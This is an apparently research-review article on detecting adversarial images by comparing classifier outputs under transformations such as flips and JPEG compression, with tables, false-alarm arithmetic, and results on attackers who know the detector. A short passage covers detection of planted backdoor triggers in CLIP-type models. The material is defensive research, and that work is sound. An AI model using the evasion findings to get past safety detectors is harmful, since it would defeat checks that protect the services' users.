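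The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting that makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger change to the image. Raising this setting on CIFAR-10 reduced two competing detectors to chance level. One flagged images with low confidence, and the other measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. The flip detector still worked well, so it measures more than confidence.

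The detector was less good at finding natural mistakes, which are images that a classifier gets wrong without any attack. On ImageNet its AUROC was 0.852, barely above the 0.842 from ranking images by confidence. Bahat and colleagues then raised the AUROC to 0.875 by training a small network on the scores from five transformations (a flip, a change of brightness curve, a change of contrast, slight blur and grayscale conversion). They used grayscale conversion only for natural mistakes, so the result does not show how useful it is against attacks.

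The detector found errors about equally well in two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without. Engineers often include mirrored images in training, and this might be expected to make the outputs for an image and its mirror image agree even when they are wrong. Bahat and colleagues suggest that training teaches the network to label each version correctly on its own. It does not directly require the two outputs to match, so they can still differ when the network is wrong.

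### Nine transformations on the same network

Liu and colleagues tested nine kinds of transformation on Inception v3, using ImageNet photographs and three attacks. They chose each threshold on a training set to maximise the share of adversarial images flagged multiplied by the share of benign images passed. They then tested each threshold on 360 other benign images and 120 adversarial examples from each attack. The table gives some of their results, with the prediction shift measured by divergence.

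| Transformation | Mean shift: benign | Mean shift: Carlini-Wagner | Mean shift: BIM | Detected: Carlini-Wagner | Detected: FGSM | Detected: BIM | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per colour | 0.062 | 2.602 | 0.014 | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Median smoothing | 0.159 | 2.961 | 2.012 | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Minimum smoothing | 0.533 | 2.849 | 5.643 | 91% | 70% | 90% | 17% |
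| Removing fine patterns | 0.030 | 1.674 | 0.081 | 99% | 82% | 13% | 16% |
| Shrinking to 0.8 and back | 0.063 | 2.404 | 0.260 | 100% | 73% | 22% | 11% |
| Horizontal flip | 0.056 | 3.003 | 0.820 | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.740 | 2.951 | 4.269 | 93% | 83% | 79% | 27% |

Minimum smoothing replaces each pixel value with the smallest one nearby. Removing fine patterns works much like JPEG compression, but it discards the finest patterns instead of rounding them.

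Almost any transformation in the table detects the Carlini-Wagner attack. Shrinking a photograph to 0.8 of its size and enlarging it again changed the classifier's output about 38 times as much for these examples as for benign images, and the detector found all 120. The same transformation found only 22% of the BIM examples. Their mean shift was 0.260, about twice the threshold of 0.127, so a few must have had large shifts while most stayed below the threshold. The mean shift can be a poor guide to the detection rate.

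At 4 bits, the BIM examples were on average more stable than the benign images. The second condition therefore does not hold, so no threshold on the size of the shift can work well.

Liu and colleagues then combined one transformation of each kind in a detector called AdvJudge. It computes nine shifts for an image and passes them to a small neural network, which scores how likely the image is to be adversarial. Over the three attacks together, AdvJudge detected 94% of adversarial images (its recall), and 92% of the images it flagged were adversarial (its precision). Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single transformation, which replaced each pixel with the largest value nearby.

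Precision depends on how common attacks are, and half of these test images (360 of 720) were adversarial. A recall of 94% means the detector correctly flagged about 338 of them. A precision of 92% then implies about 29 false alarms, or roughly 8% of the benign images. The same detector would have much lower precision on a stream of mostly benign images.

AdvJudge was also trained on the three attacks it was tested on, so its result is weak evidence about how it would handle others. One of its failures suggests that the network could be improved even for these three. It classified a Carlini-Wagner example as benign, although the example's published shifts exceed the thresholds for all nine single transformations, so any one of those detectors would have flagged it. (Two of the nine values look like a copying error, but the other seven detectors would still have flagged the example.) Analysis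 of the network showed that it had learned to treat a large shift under random noise as evidence that an image was benign, the reverse of the usual rule.

### Why many BIM examples survive

Liu and colleagues do not explain why BIM examples are so stable. Xu and colleagues suspect that BIM and FGSM make larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and that squeezing is mainly suited to small changes. Their ImageNet measurements fit this only partly. Size in the table is the Euclidean distance between the original and attacked images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The detection rate is for their three transformations combined.

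| Attack | Aim | Size of change | Confidence in wrong label (%) | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any wrong label | 3.01 | 64.0 | 43.4 |
| BIM | any wrong label | 1.41 | 99.7 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | any wrong label | 0.73 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, limiting the largest change | a chosen label | 1.31 | 90.3 | 97.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean | a chosen label | 0.67 | 76.3 | 91.5 |
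| Carlini-Wagner, limiting the number of pixels | a chosen label | 6.83 | 91.8 | 98.2 |

The size of an attack's changes can't fully explain how often the detector missed it. BIM and the first Carlini-Wagner version changed the images by nearly the same amount, but the detector missed about a third of the BIM examples and only 2% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. The Carlini-Wagner version that alters few pixels made by far the largest changes and was still easy to detect. Size must matter to some extent, though, because larger FGSM changes are harder for JPEG compression to undo.

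How far the attack goes past the decision boundary may matter more. The Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop just across it, whereas BIM keeps taking steps that make the correct label less likely. The wrong class can then score so far above the correct one that the image is still misclassified after the transformation.

The softmax function also makes probabilities less sensitive to changes in a large raw-score lead. Suppose there are two classes and a transformation reduces the wrong class's lead by 3. If the lead was 2, the probability of the wrong class falls from 0.88 to 0.27 and the divergence is about 0.83. If the lead was 10, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991 and the divergence is less than 0.001. This would explain why BIM examples can be more stable than benign photographs, many of which the classifier labels with much less confidence.

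High confidence alone does not protect an attack. The flip detector still caught Carlini-Wagner examples when Bahat and colleagues raised the attack's confidence setting. On CIFAR-10, the version of Carlini-Wagner that limits the largest change produced slightly more confident examples than BIM (98% versus 95%), but feature squeezing caught 98% of them and only 55% of the BIM examples. Confident BIM examples were also the easier ones to undo in the printing test by Kurakin and colleagues.

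Whether an attack targets a specific class could explain part of the difference. In the table, the detector did worst on the three attacks that accept any wrong label. Such an attack can settle on a class that already resembles the picture, such as a similar breed of dog, and the real content of the photograph may still support that label after the transformation. An attack aimed at an arbitrary class lacks this support, so its label depends almost entirely on the added pattern. Targeting can't explain the whole difference, since flips detected untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks with an AUROC of at least 0.94. BIM examples most likely benefit both from a wrong class that resembles the picture and from being pushed well inside that class's region, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

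Rougher transformations detect more adversarial examples than shrinking does. In tests by Liu and colleagues, minimum smoothing detected 90% of the BIM examples, and rotation by 30° detected 79%. Both also changed the outputs for benign images more than shrinking did, with mean shifts of 0.533 and 0.740, and caused more false alarms.

### JPEG compression and repeated small changes

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, built a detector that uses very light JPEG compression, at quality 92. The divergence depends on direction, so they compute it both ways and use the smaller value. The detector needs only one extra classification per image and does not need the classifier's training data. They used the same setting for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose images differ greatly in size.

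On MNIST's handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.96 for Carlini-Wagner attacks but 0.57 to 0.76 for FGSM. Projected gradient descent is a version of BIM that starts from a random point. As its limit on the change to each pixel rose from 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.80. This would be expected if stronger iterative attacks push images further past the boundary.

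Bahat and colleagues, by contrast, call projected gradient descent a weak attack that their flip detector detected easily. They omit the details, so it is hard to tell whether their attack made smaller changes or had a different aim. The low detection rates for BIM in the other two studies are a good reason not to generalise from this remark.

Kantaros and colleagues compared their detector with MagNet, an earlier detector that passes each image through a network trained to reconstruct benign images. MagNet performed about as well as theirs on the digits. On ImageNet, the researchers could not train the reconstruction network within two weeks, so a transformation that needs no training has a practical advantage.

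In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) used a classifier that sorted photographs into 15 classes, such as submarine, lighthouse and container ship. Their detector applied a transformation to each image up to 60 times, gradually increasing its strength, and measured how much the probability of the original label had changed at each step. It flagged the image if the change at any step exceeded the mean for benign images by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

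At one early shrinking step, that probability changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for benign images and 31.4 points for FGSM examples. Over all steps, shrinking detected 85.3% of the FGSM examples and shifting the image detected 93.7%, both with no false alarms. The lack of false alarms is a little surprising, because the rule gives a threshold of about 4.9 points at that shrinking step, but the probability for at least one of the 1,000 benign images used to set it changed by 12.1 points. Each image also had sixty chances to exceed a threshold, which should produce more false alarms than a single chance would.

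The test was probably also easier than the ImageNet ones. It had only 15 classes and the classifier was right 93% of the time, so many benign images should have been far from any decision boundary. Mekala and colleagues tested only FGSM and left Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool for later work.

### The detectors on similar terms

The headline figures have different false alarm rates and cover different mixes of attacks. The next table separates the attacks and adds the number of times the classifier runs per image, which accounts for most of the computation. A dash means there is no separate figure.

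| Detector | Runs per image | False alarm rate | Carlini-Wagner detected | BIM detected | FGSM detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahat and colleagues: flip | 2 | 1% | 98% | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues: flip | 2 | 12% | 99% | 41% | 80% |
| Liu and colleagues: shrinking to 0.8 | 2 | 11% | 100% | 22% | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues: three combined | 4 | 8% | 92–100% | 64% | 43% |
| Mekala and colleagues: repeated shrinking | up to 61 | 0% | – | – | 85% |

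All the entries are for ImageNet photographs, though the last covers only the 15 selected classes. A single transformation that takes little computation is clearly enough to detect Carlini-Wagner attacks made without knowledge of the detector. The flip detector did this with very few false alarms, while the slightly higher detection rates listed below it came with about ten times as many false alarms.

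The results of the two studies that tested both BIM and FGSM differ on which is harder to detect, probably because the attacks differed in size. Xu and colleagues let FGSM change each pixel value by about two levels out of 255 and BIM by about one, so their BIM attack was gentler. Liu and colleagues limited both attacks to 0.1, which they call low. If that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, it is about 25 levels, which is not low. A detection rate for BIM is therefore not very informative without the size of the change.

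The way researchers set the threshold also matters. Xu et al. and Mekala et al. used only benign images. Liu et al. and Kantaros et al. also used adversarial images, which gives a detector some advance knowledge of the attacks it will face. An operator who doesn't know what attack to expect can only use benign images.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors still use the same comparison, often as one part of a larger system. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) describes a detector with two networks, one trained on ordinary images and the other on copies compressed with JPEG2000 at a quality factor of 80%. Training the second network on compressed images should reduce the mismatch with its inputs, which could reduce false alarms, but the operator has to train and run an additional network.

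After an FGSM attack with a strength of 0.02, the ordinary network classified 62.72% of the images correctly and the second network 81.59%, so compression suppressed part of the attack, as in the older studies. The detection rate is the share of all attacked images that the detector flags, including those on which the attack failed. Because the ordinary network still classified most of the FGSM images correctly, this rate can't be compared with those from Xu and colleagues, who counted only successful attacks. Their detector flagged 86% of the successful attacks on ImageNet but only 25% of the failed ones.

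The 2025 paper set its threshold high enough to pass every clean image, with an extra margin for CIFAR-10. This is stricter than allowing 5% false alarms and would naturally lower the detection rate.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that protects CLIP-type models, which connect images with text. The detector compares an image with a collection of general text prompts. It measures how strongly the image matches different categories of prompt, how the matches relate to one another, how far they depart from those of clean images, and how stable they are under weak transformations. A small trained model then classifies this profile as clean or adversarial. Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the profiles provide a useful complementary signal. Stability is only one of several measurements, so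 the detector's overall performance can't be credited to it alone.

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, follow the older procedure more closely. They want to protect models that describe pictures in words. Such a model has no fixed list of classes, so there is no single set of class probabilities to compare. The detector instead compares the image embeddings that the model computes before it writes any text. It makes ten altered copies of the picture with large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and computes

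s = (1/K) Σ_k sim(z(x), z(T_k(x)))

where K is 10, z(x) is the embedding of the original picture, T_k(x) is the k-th copy, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The picture passes if s is at or above a threshold. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold on clean pictures so that 5% of them fail, the same target that Xu and colleagues used. The eleven embeddings take a single batch of computation, which is much cheaper than writing eleven descriptions.

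If a picture fails, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and a second check compares the descriptions. This clears about 1% more of the clean pictures. If a picture also fails this check, a separate language model merges the eleven descriptions, keeping what most of them agree on and dropping details that appear in only one or two. For example, it would keep a red and white stop sign that appears in several descriptions but drop parked cars that appear in only one.

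M-Attack, one of the three attacks chosen for the tests, uses crops while constructing the adversarial picture. This may help the picture survive one of the detector's transformations, even if the attacker does not know about the detector.

Kadvil and colleagues accept false alarms to miss fewer attacks. A clean picture that fails both checks still gets a description, but the description takes longer and may lose some detail. False alarms matter more when a detector rejects every flagged image.

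## False alarms and attackers who know the detector

A threshold that works in a test may produce far too many false alarms in use, and an attacker who learns how a detector works may be able to evade it.

### Setting a threshold on benign images

The simplest rule uses only benign images and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them exceeds it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which describes a detector for models that process images and text, uses a share of 2%.

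Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a version of this rule that allows for the size of the sample. Their detector combines a score from the classifier's internal layers with one that measures how much the output moves under slight transformations. The operator sorts the scores of n benign images from smallest to largest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

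and α is the target false alarm rate. For 99 images and a target of 5%, k is 95. If a new benign image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the last five are above the threshold. With fewer than 19 images, k is larger than n and the rule gives no usable threshold.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over many possible samples, and the rate in a single small sample can be far from it. When Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 benign CIFAR-10 images and aimed for 5%, one draw in twenty gave a false alarm rate above 8.3%. With 2,500 images, the rate rarely differed by more than half a percentage point from one draw to the next.

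A larger sample does not help if the images change after the operator sets the threshold. Yun and colleagues set a threshold on clean images and applied it to benign images that had been altered. They then set a new threshold for each kind of alteration.

| Benign images | False alarms, old threshold (%) | False alarms, new threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness | 5.22 | 5.36 |
| Changed contrast | 4.68 | 4.50 |
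| Blurred | 6.46 | 5.04 |
| Noisy | 35.00 | 5.22 |
| Pixelated | 78.78 | 4.88 |

If a website starts accepting tiny pictures that someone has enlarged, a detector like this one could flag most of them. Raising the threshold fixes the false alarms, but it can only lower the share of attacks the detector finds.

Smaller differences between image collections can also cause false alarms. *USAD* (2026) describes a test that compares whole batches of images with a benign reference set. With a strict threshold, the test could flag batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10. Loosening the threshold until it flagged only 1% of those batches fixed this, and the test still detected more than 99% of attacked batches. A batch provides much more evidence than one image, so a detector that judges images one at a time has less room to loosen its threshold without missing attacks.

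Thresholds also depend on the classifier and the strength of the transformation. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of medical scans, measures how far added noise moves a prediction and recommends choosing the threshold by hand for each model. Using stronger noise and a correspondingly higher threshold caught more attacks but also caused more false alarms. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the threshold more than doubled when images went from 5 bits per colour to 4, so an operator who made that change but kept the old threshold would get more false alarms than planned.

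### How many alarms are right

Suppose a detector finds 85% of adversarial images and flags 5% of benign ones, which is roughly what the better detectors achieved against uninformed attacks. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, then among 1,000 images the detector flags

- 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 adversarial images, and
- 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 benign images.

That makes about 51 alarms, of which fewer than one is right. The share of correct alarms is 0.85/50.8, or 1.7%. In general, with a share p of adversarial images, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, it is

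pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The next table compares this detector with one that has a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the figures that Bahat and colleagues reported for flips and targeted attacks.

| Adversarial images | Correct alarms at 85% and 5% | Correct alarms at 98% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

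If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the first detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.085% for half of its alarms to be right. Even measuring a rate that low is difficult, because a test would need nearly 12,000 benign images to produce ten false alarms.

The AUROC can hide this problem because it also includes thresholds that no operator would accept. *NeuroTrace* (2026) therefore also reports the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. Allowing fewer false alarms can greatly lower the detection rate. Yun and colleagues detected 87% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false alarm rate but only 58% at 1%.

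Their figures can also be used to estimate when a detector is worth having. Without one, the classifier labelled 92.5% of benign images and 25.8% of FGSM examples correctly. If flagging a benign image counts as an error and flagging an attack counts as a success, these figures become 91.8% and 71.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector then improves overall accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of images are adversarial, or about 5.7% at a 5% false-alarm rate. This estimate treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm, the detector can be worthwhile even when attacks are much rarer.

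### What a flag can trigger

When most alarms are false, the response to a flag should take little effort or be easy to reverse. One option is to run a second check that takes more work than the first. If the second check cleared 90% of the false alarms in the example and kept 90% of the real ones, the share of correct alarms would rise from 1.7% to about 13%. But it has to differ from the first check, or it will tend to flag the same benign pictures.

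A person can also review the flagged images. The reviewer only has to notice that a picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, which doesn't require seeing the attacker's changes, so the review would also catch some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A service that receives a million images a day would have to review about 51,000, and only one in 60 of those would be adversarial. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop looking carefully.

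Refusing the image is the harshest response. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) considers detectors for driving, content moderation and access control, and assumes that the service already has a meaningful fallback for refused images. A door lock can require a code instead of a face. A car has to keep driving while its software handles a flagged road sign, so it can refuse the image only if it has another sensor or a safe way to slow down. Bahat and colleagues also warn that an attacker might manipulate a trained detector into rejecting images that the classifier labels correctly.

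Using several transformations can find attacks that a single one misses, but the false alarms add up. If three checks each flag 5% of benign images and the service acts on any flag, it will act on between 5% and 15% of benign images, or 14.3% if the checks' errors are independent. To keep the total at 5%, each check would have to flag fewer benign images, and would find fewer attacks by itself.

Xu and colleagues limited the extra false alarms by applying one threshold to the largest of their three shifts. This threshold was much higher than the one for 5-bit rounding alone, so the combined detector can pass an image that the 5-bit check would flag. Its detection rate was still about four percentage points higher than that of the best single transformation. Bahat and colleagues found that averaging several shifts, or taking the largest, worked about as well as using one transformation against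 attackers who didn't know about the detector.

The extra runs of the classifier take little time. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, ResNet-50 took about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, or 8 milliseconds if the image was first compressed as a JPEG. A detector that classifies both the original and the compressed image would need about 13 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for many services.

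### Attacks designed to pass the detector

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that attackers who knew the defence could defeat feature squeezing, and other combinations of weak defences, with only small changes to the images.

Bahat and colleagues responded to this kind of result by testing their own detector. They claim that even an attacker who knows everything about it must visibly distort the image to evade it. Their figures support this for targeted attacks with one setting of the detector. The table shows how often attacks evaded the detector at a 1% false alarm rate, and how much they changed pixel values on average, on the 0 to 255 scale.

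| Attacker | Transformation | Softmax temperature | Evaded (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | flip | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Informed | flip | 1 | 100 | 1.64 |
| Informed | slight zoom | 1 | 97 | 1.71 |
| Informed | flip | 0.12 | 53 | 7.54 |
| Informed | slight zoom | 0.16 | 55 | 6.84 |

At the normal temperature of 1, attackers who knew the detector nearly always succeeded, and their changes to the image were invisible. Lowering the temperature makes the comparison depend mainly on the few highest-ranking classes. About half of the attacks then failed, and the rest left distortions that a person could easily notice. Those distortions don't help expose attacks in a fully automatic service, because nobody looks at the pictures.

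The claim does not extend to attackers who will accept any wrong label. These attackers also had to make larger changes than they would without the detector, but the changes were still not easily visible. Bahat and colleagues consider these attacks less interesting on ImageNet because many of its classes are closely related, such as similar breeds of dog. That is reasonable for dog breeds, but any wrong label could be harmful in other applications.

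No one seems to have independently confirmed these results, which come from 250 ImageNet photographs. Confirmation matters because researchers can easily test their own defences too gently. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, call the lack of honest effort in such tests a common pitfall.

Yun and colleagues also attacked their own detector. With a 5% false alarm rate, it stopped more than 99% of projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker did know, the classifier and detector together withstood only 21% to 23% of attacks of the same size. That share rose to about 93% when the classifier had been trained to resist adversarial examples. A detector may therefore be more useful as an addition to a robust classifier than as a replacement for one.

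### JPEG and learned compression as defences

A service can also compress every image before classifying it, without trying to detect attacks. This produces no false alarms, but any damage from compression affects the reported label. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* compares JPEG at quality 25 with two learned methods, ELIC and HiFiC, which use neural networks to encode and rebuild the picture. The table gives accuracy in percent under BIM attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

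| Classifier | Compression | No attack | Uninformed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 100 | 4 | – |
| ResNet-50 | JPEG | 100 | 98 | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | ELIC | 98 | 98 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | HiFiC | 98 | 96 | 20 |
| Vision transformer | none | 100 | 1 | – |
| Vision transformer | JPEG | 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | ELIC | 99 | 97 | 20 |
| Vision transformer | HiFiC | 100 | 98 | 8 |

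JPEG compression protected ResNet-50 almost perfectly against attackers who did not expect it, but protected the vision transformer only about half the time. When attackers did expect it, the transformer's accuracy was 4%, worse than random guessing among the test's ten classes. Milder compression protected less even when attackers did not expect it, leaving ResNet-50 with only 15% accuracy at JPEG quality 95.

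The ten classes were chosen to be easy to tell apart, which explains the perfect scores on unattacked images. On 1,000 photographs from all ImageNet classes, every form of compression lowered accuracy without an attack, and ResNet-50 lost more than the transformer.

In the same study, compressing an image with JPEG five times in a row seemed to work much better, keeping accuracy on the ten classes above 90% even under the informed attack. High accuracy can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was too weak to test it. Räber and colleagues, from the same research group, later found shortcomings in the earlier evaluation and repeated the comparison with stronger attacks on the full ImageNet validation set. Under informed attacks of up to 4 levels, a single round of JPEG left ResNet-50 with 5.2% accuracy and the transformer with 0.9%.

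Learned methods that rebuild realistic detail held up better, though most attacks still succeeded. With CRDR, one of these methods, accuracy was 34.5% for ResNet-50 and 28.3% for the transformer at 4 levels, and fell to 8.0% and 2.5% at 16 levels. Räber and colleagues attribute the advantage to realism, since the rebuilt images resemble ordinary photographs and the invented detail may cover the attacker's changes.

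These experiments did not include a detector that compares the classifier's outputs before and after compression. An attacker who knows about such a detector has to control both outputs, which should be harder than controlling one, but the results for feature squeezing and flips show that it is often still possible.

### Planted triggers and ordinary compression

Compression can also disable a detector even when the attacker doesn't know about it. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for planted triggers, patterns that make a model give an answer chosen by someone who tampered with its training. It hides more and more of the picture and tracks the model's embedding. The embedding changes gradually for a benign picture, but for one with a trigger it hardly changes until enough of the trigger is hidden, and then it jumps. Because the trigger keeps the output unusually stable,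 a check that flags large shifts under a mild transformation could miss such an image.

When Huang and colleagues saved the images as JPEG files, detection on a CLIP-type vision transformer failed completely below quality 40. On a smaller ResNet-18 with a different trigger, detection barely changed down to quality 20, where it declined slightly because the trigger sometimes stopped working. Huang and colleagues suspect that compression removes more fine detail from the larger images used with the transformer, but the two tests also differed in the model, the trigger and the images themselves.

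The detector also had false alarm rates of 17% to 28%. On the CLIP-type transformer, it found 96% of the triggered images and flagged 26% of the benign ones. With one test image in twenty containing a trigger, a high proportion, only about 16% of the alarms would have been right.

### A cheap filter or false assurance

Supporters can fairly describe these detectors as filters that need little computation. Many attackers may reuse an existing method or copy images that worked elsewhere, without knowing what checks a particular service runs. Yun and colleagues tested an attacker who could send 1,000 queries to the classifier and see its outputs, but did not account for the detector. The classifier withstood 5.5% of these attacks alone and 97.6% with the detector. Attackers who know the detector have to do extra work and usually make larger changes to the image.

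Critics can just as fairly say that passing the check gives false assurance. An attacker with a valuable target, such as a face-recognition lock, has good reason to study the detector and needs only one image that works. In published tests, detectors mostly perform poorly against attackers who know how they work, and an operator who trusts the check may neglect other safeguards.

Suppose again that one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and that the flip detector checks every image. If all the attackers are uninformed, 2% of their images pass, and the chance that an image that passes is adversarial is about 1 in 49,000. If all the attackers are informed and the detector uses its normal temperature, all their images pass, and the chance is about 1 in 990. That is slightly higher than before the check, because the detector has removed only benign images.

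## Tests sorted by object size and fine detail

Photographs of small objects are likely to cause false alarms in a detector that compares outputs, because all the evidence for the label is in a few pixels.

For a classifier with a 224-pixel input, software usually reduces a photograph's short side to 224 pixels. This scales a 1600 by 1200 photograph by 224/1200, or about 0.187, so an object 40 pixels wide and 40 high ends up about 7.5 pixels wide and covers about 56 pixels instead of 1,600. The resized photograph is 299 pixels wide, and the software normally keeps only the middle 224, so it cuts out objects near the left or right edge.

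An object 7.5 pixels across is narrower than an 8-pixel-wide JPEG block but usually straddles four of them. It is less than half as wide as the 16-pixel patches that many vision transformers cut an image into, and it fills only about a fifth of a patch even when it lies entirely inside one.

An object that occupies 7.5 by 7.5 pixels leaves only about 56 pixels for any further transformation to work on. After grayscale conversion, an orange that appears large in the image is still easy to recognise by its dimpled peel, but at 7.5 pixels an orange and a lime are both round spots that differ almost only in colour, which the conversion removes.

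JPEG compression rounds away weak, fine patterns. A wheel on a small car may be only 1.5 pixels wide. In a JPEG block, the wave pattern with index u has stripes 8/u pixels wide, so a detail of that size depends mainly on patterns with an index of 5 or more, which encoders usually round heavily. If the car fills the frame, each wheel spans several blocks, and much of its shape survives in the patterns with wider stripes. Compressing the full-size photograph before shrinking it also does less damage. The 40-pixel object then covers at least 25 blocks, and each pixel of the reduced image averages about 29 original ones, which cancels part of the rounding error.

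When a 224-pixel image is reduced to half its width and height, an object just under 8 pixels across shrinks to just under 4, or about 14 pixels in total. Enlarging the image again spreads those pixels over the object's original area. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel in the same way, but a small object has fewer pixels over which the rounding errors can average out.

### Losses by size in object detection

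The clearest results by object size come from object-detection programs, which draw a box around each object they find. In *Lost in Compression* (2022), Bhowmik, Barker and colleagues tested three such programs on 640-by-512-pixel thermal street images of people, bicycles and cars. At JPEG quality 5, average precision fell by more than 80%. Retraining the programs on equally compressed images reduced the loss to about a quarter of the original precision.

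The breakdown by size covers the retrained programs. Tiny objects also count as small ones.

| Size class | Area in pixels | Objects in the test set | Loss of average precision at quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | up to 20 × 20 | 1,627 | 36% |
| Small, including tiny | up to 32 × 32 | 5,352 | about 35% |
| Medium | up to 96 × 96 | 5,270 | 19% |
| Large | above 96 × 96 | 1,060 | little change |

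The programs had been retrained on compressed images, so most of the remaining loss in performance should come from missing detail. That loss was almost twice as large for small objects as for medium ones. Programs without retraining would probably lose more in every class. At quality 50 and above, compression had little effect on performance for objects of any size.

Bicycles were the most sensitive of the three kinds of object. Bhowmik and colleagues suggest that strong compression hides their thin frames, and that a bicycle seen from the front is little more than a line. If so, the width of an object's parts matters as well as the area of its bounding box.

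In *First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, Gandor and Nalepa (2022) tested nine object-detection programs, without retraining them, on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They saved each photograph at every JPEG quality from 1 to 100. Average precision fell slowly from quality 96 to about 40, then faster. Precision for small objects, again those below 32 by 32 pixels, started at about half that for medium ones and declined more steeply. Large objects lost little precision until the quality was low.

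The curve for small objects was also more erratic than the others. Gandor and Nalepa attribute this to small objects covering few JPEG blocks. The result then depends heavily on the rounding in each block, whereas these effects average out over the many blocks of a large object.

Part of the gap between sizes comes from the scoring. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, reaches a threshold. Shifting a 20-pixel square box 3 pixels to the right of the true box gives a ratio of 17/23, or 0.74. The same shift gives a 200-pixel box a ratio of 197/203, or 0.97. The main score in this study averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, of which the large box passes all ten and the small one only five. Bhowmik and colleagues used only the 0.5 threshold, which both boxes pass, so misplaced boxes are a less likely explanation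 for their result.

A whole-image classifier draws no boxes, so that part of the loss does not apply to it. Many lost objects don't matter to it either, since a picture of a kitchen can keep the label "refrigerator" after a cup on the table has become unrecognisable. But if the label depends on a small object, the missing detail should matter at least as much as it does for a detector, because classifiers usually work on smaller images. Shrinking one of the thermal images to 224 pixels on its short side would reduce a 20-pixel-wide object to about 9 pixels.

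### Object size and whole-image classifiers

On ImageNet, object size is only weakly related to accuracy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the average share of the picture that each class of object fills, which ranges from 1.5% for swimming trunks to 85.6% for spider webs. The correlation between this share and classification accuracy was 0.14. If the relation is roughly linear, size accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

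This is limited evidence against a simple rule that small objects are hard to classify. The networks date from 2014 or earlier, and the tests used untransformed photographs. The figures are also averages over whole classes, so they do not compare small and large examples of the same object. Context can also make a small object easier to identify. Swimming trunks, for example, usually appear with a swimmer.

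ImageNet also contains few very small objects. Even the 1.5% for swimming trunks corresponds to a square about 27 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, with 13 times the area of the object in the worked example. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that 43% of the object boxes in Open Images, another public collection, cover less than 1% of the picture. In the ImageNet challenge data, the side lengths of the boxes are spread almost evenly, so about a tenth of the boxes should have sides shorter than a tenth of the picture's side and therefore cover less than 1% of its area. A tolerance measured on ImageNet may not hold for a service whose pictures are more like those in Open Images.

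*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) tests classifiers on whole photographs and on crops around the object in the same photographs. The images come from ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied positions and rooms. Accuracy was about 20% to 30% higher on the crops for all the networks tested, and for bananas it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Cropping makes the object larger in the classifier's input, but it also removes the clutter around it, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone. Even on the crops, accuracy stayed well below the ImageNet level.

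### Small details in multimodal models

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) tests multimodal models on questions about text in photographs, sorted into three groups by how much of the picture the answer occupies. Between the group with the largest answers and the group with the smallest, accuracy fell by 24 percentage points for BLIP-2, 23 for InstructBLIP, 12 for Qwen-VL and 11 for LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only about 3 points and was highest on the middle group.

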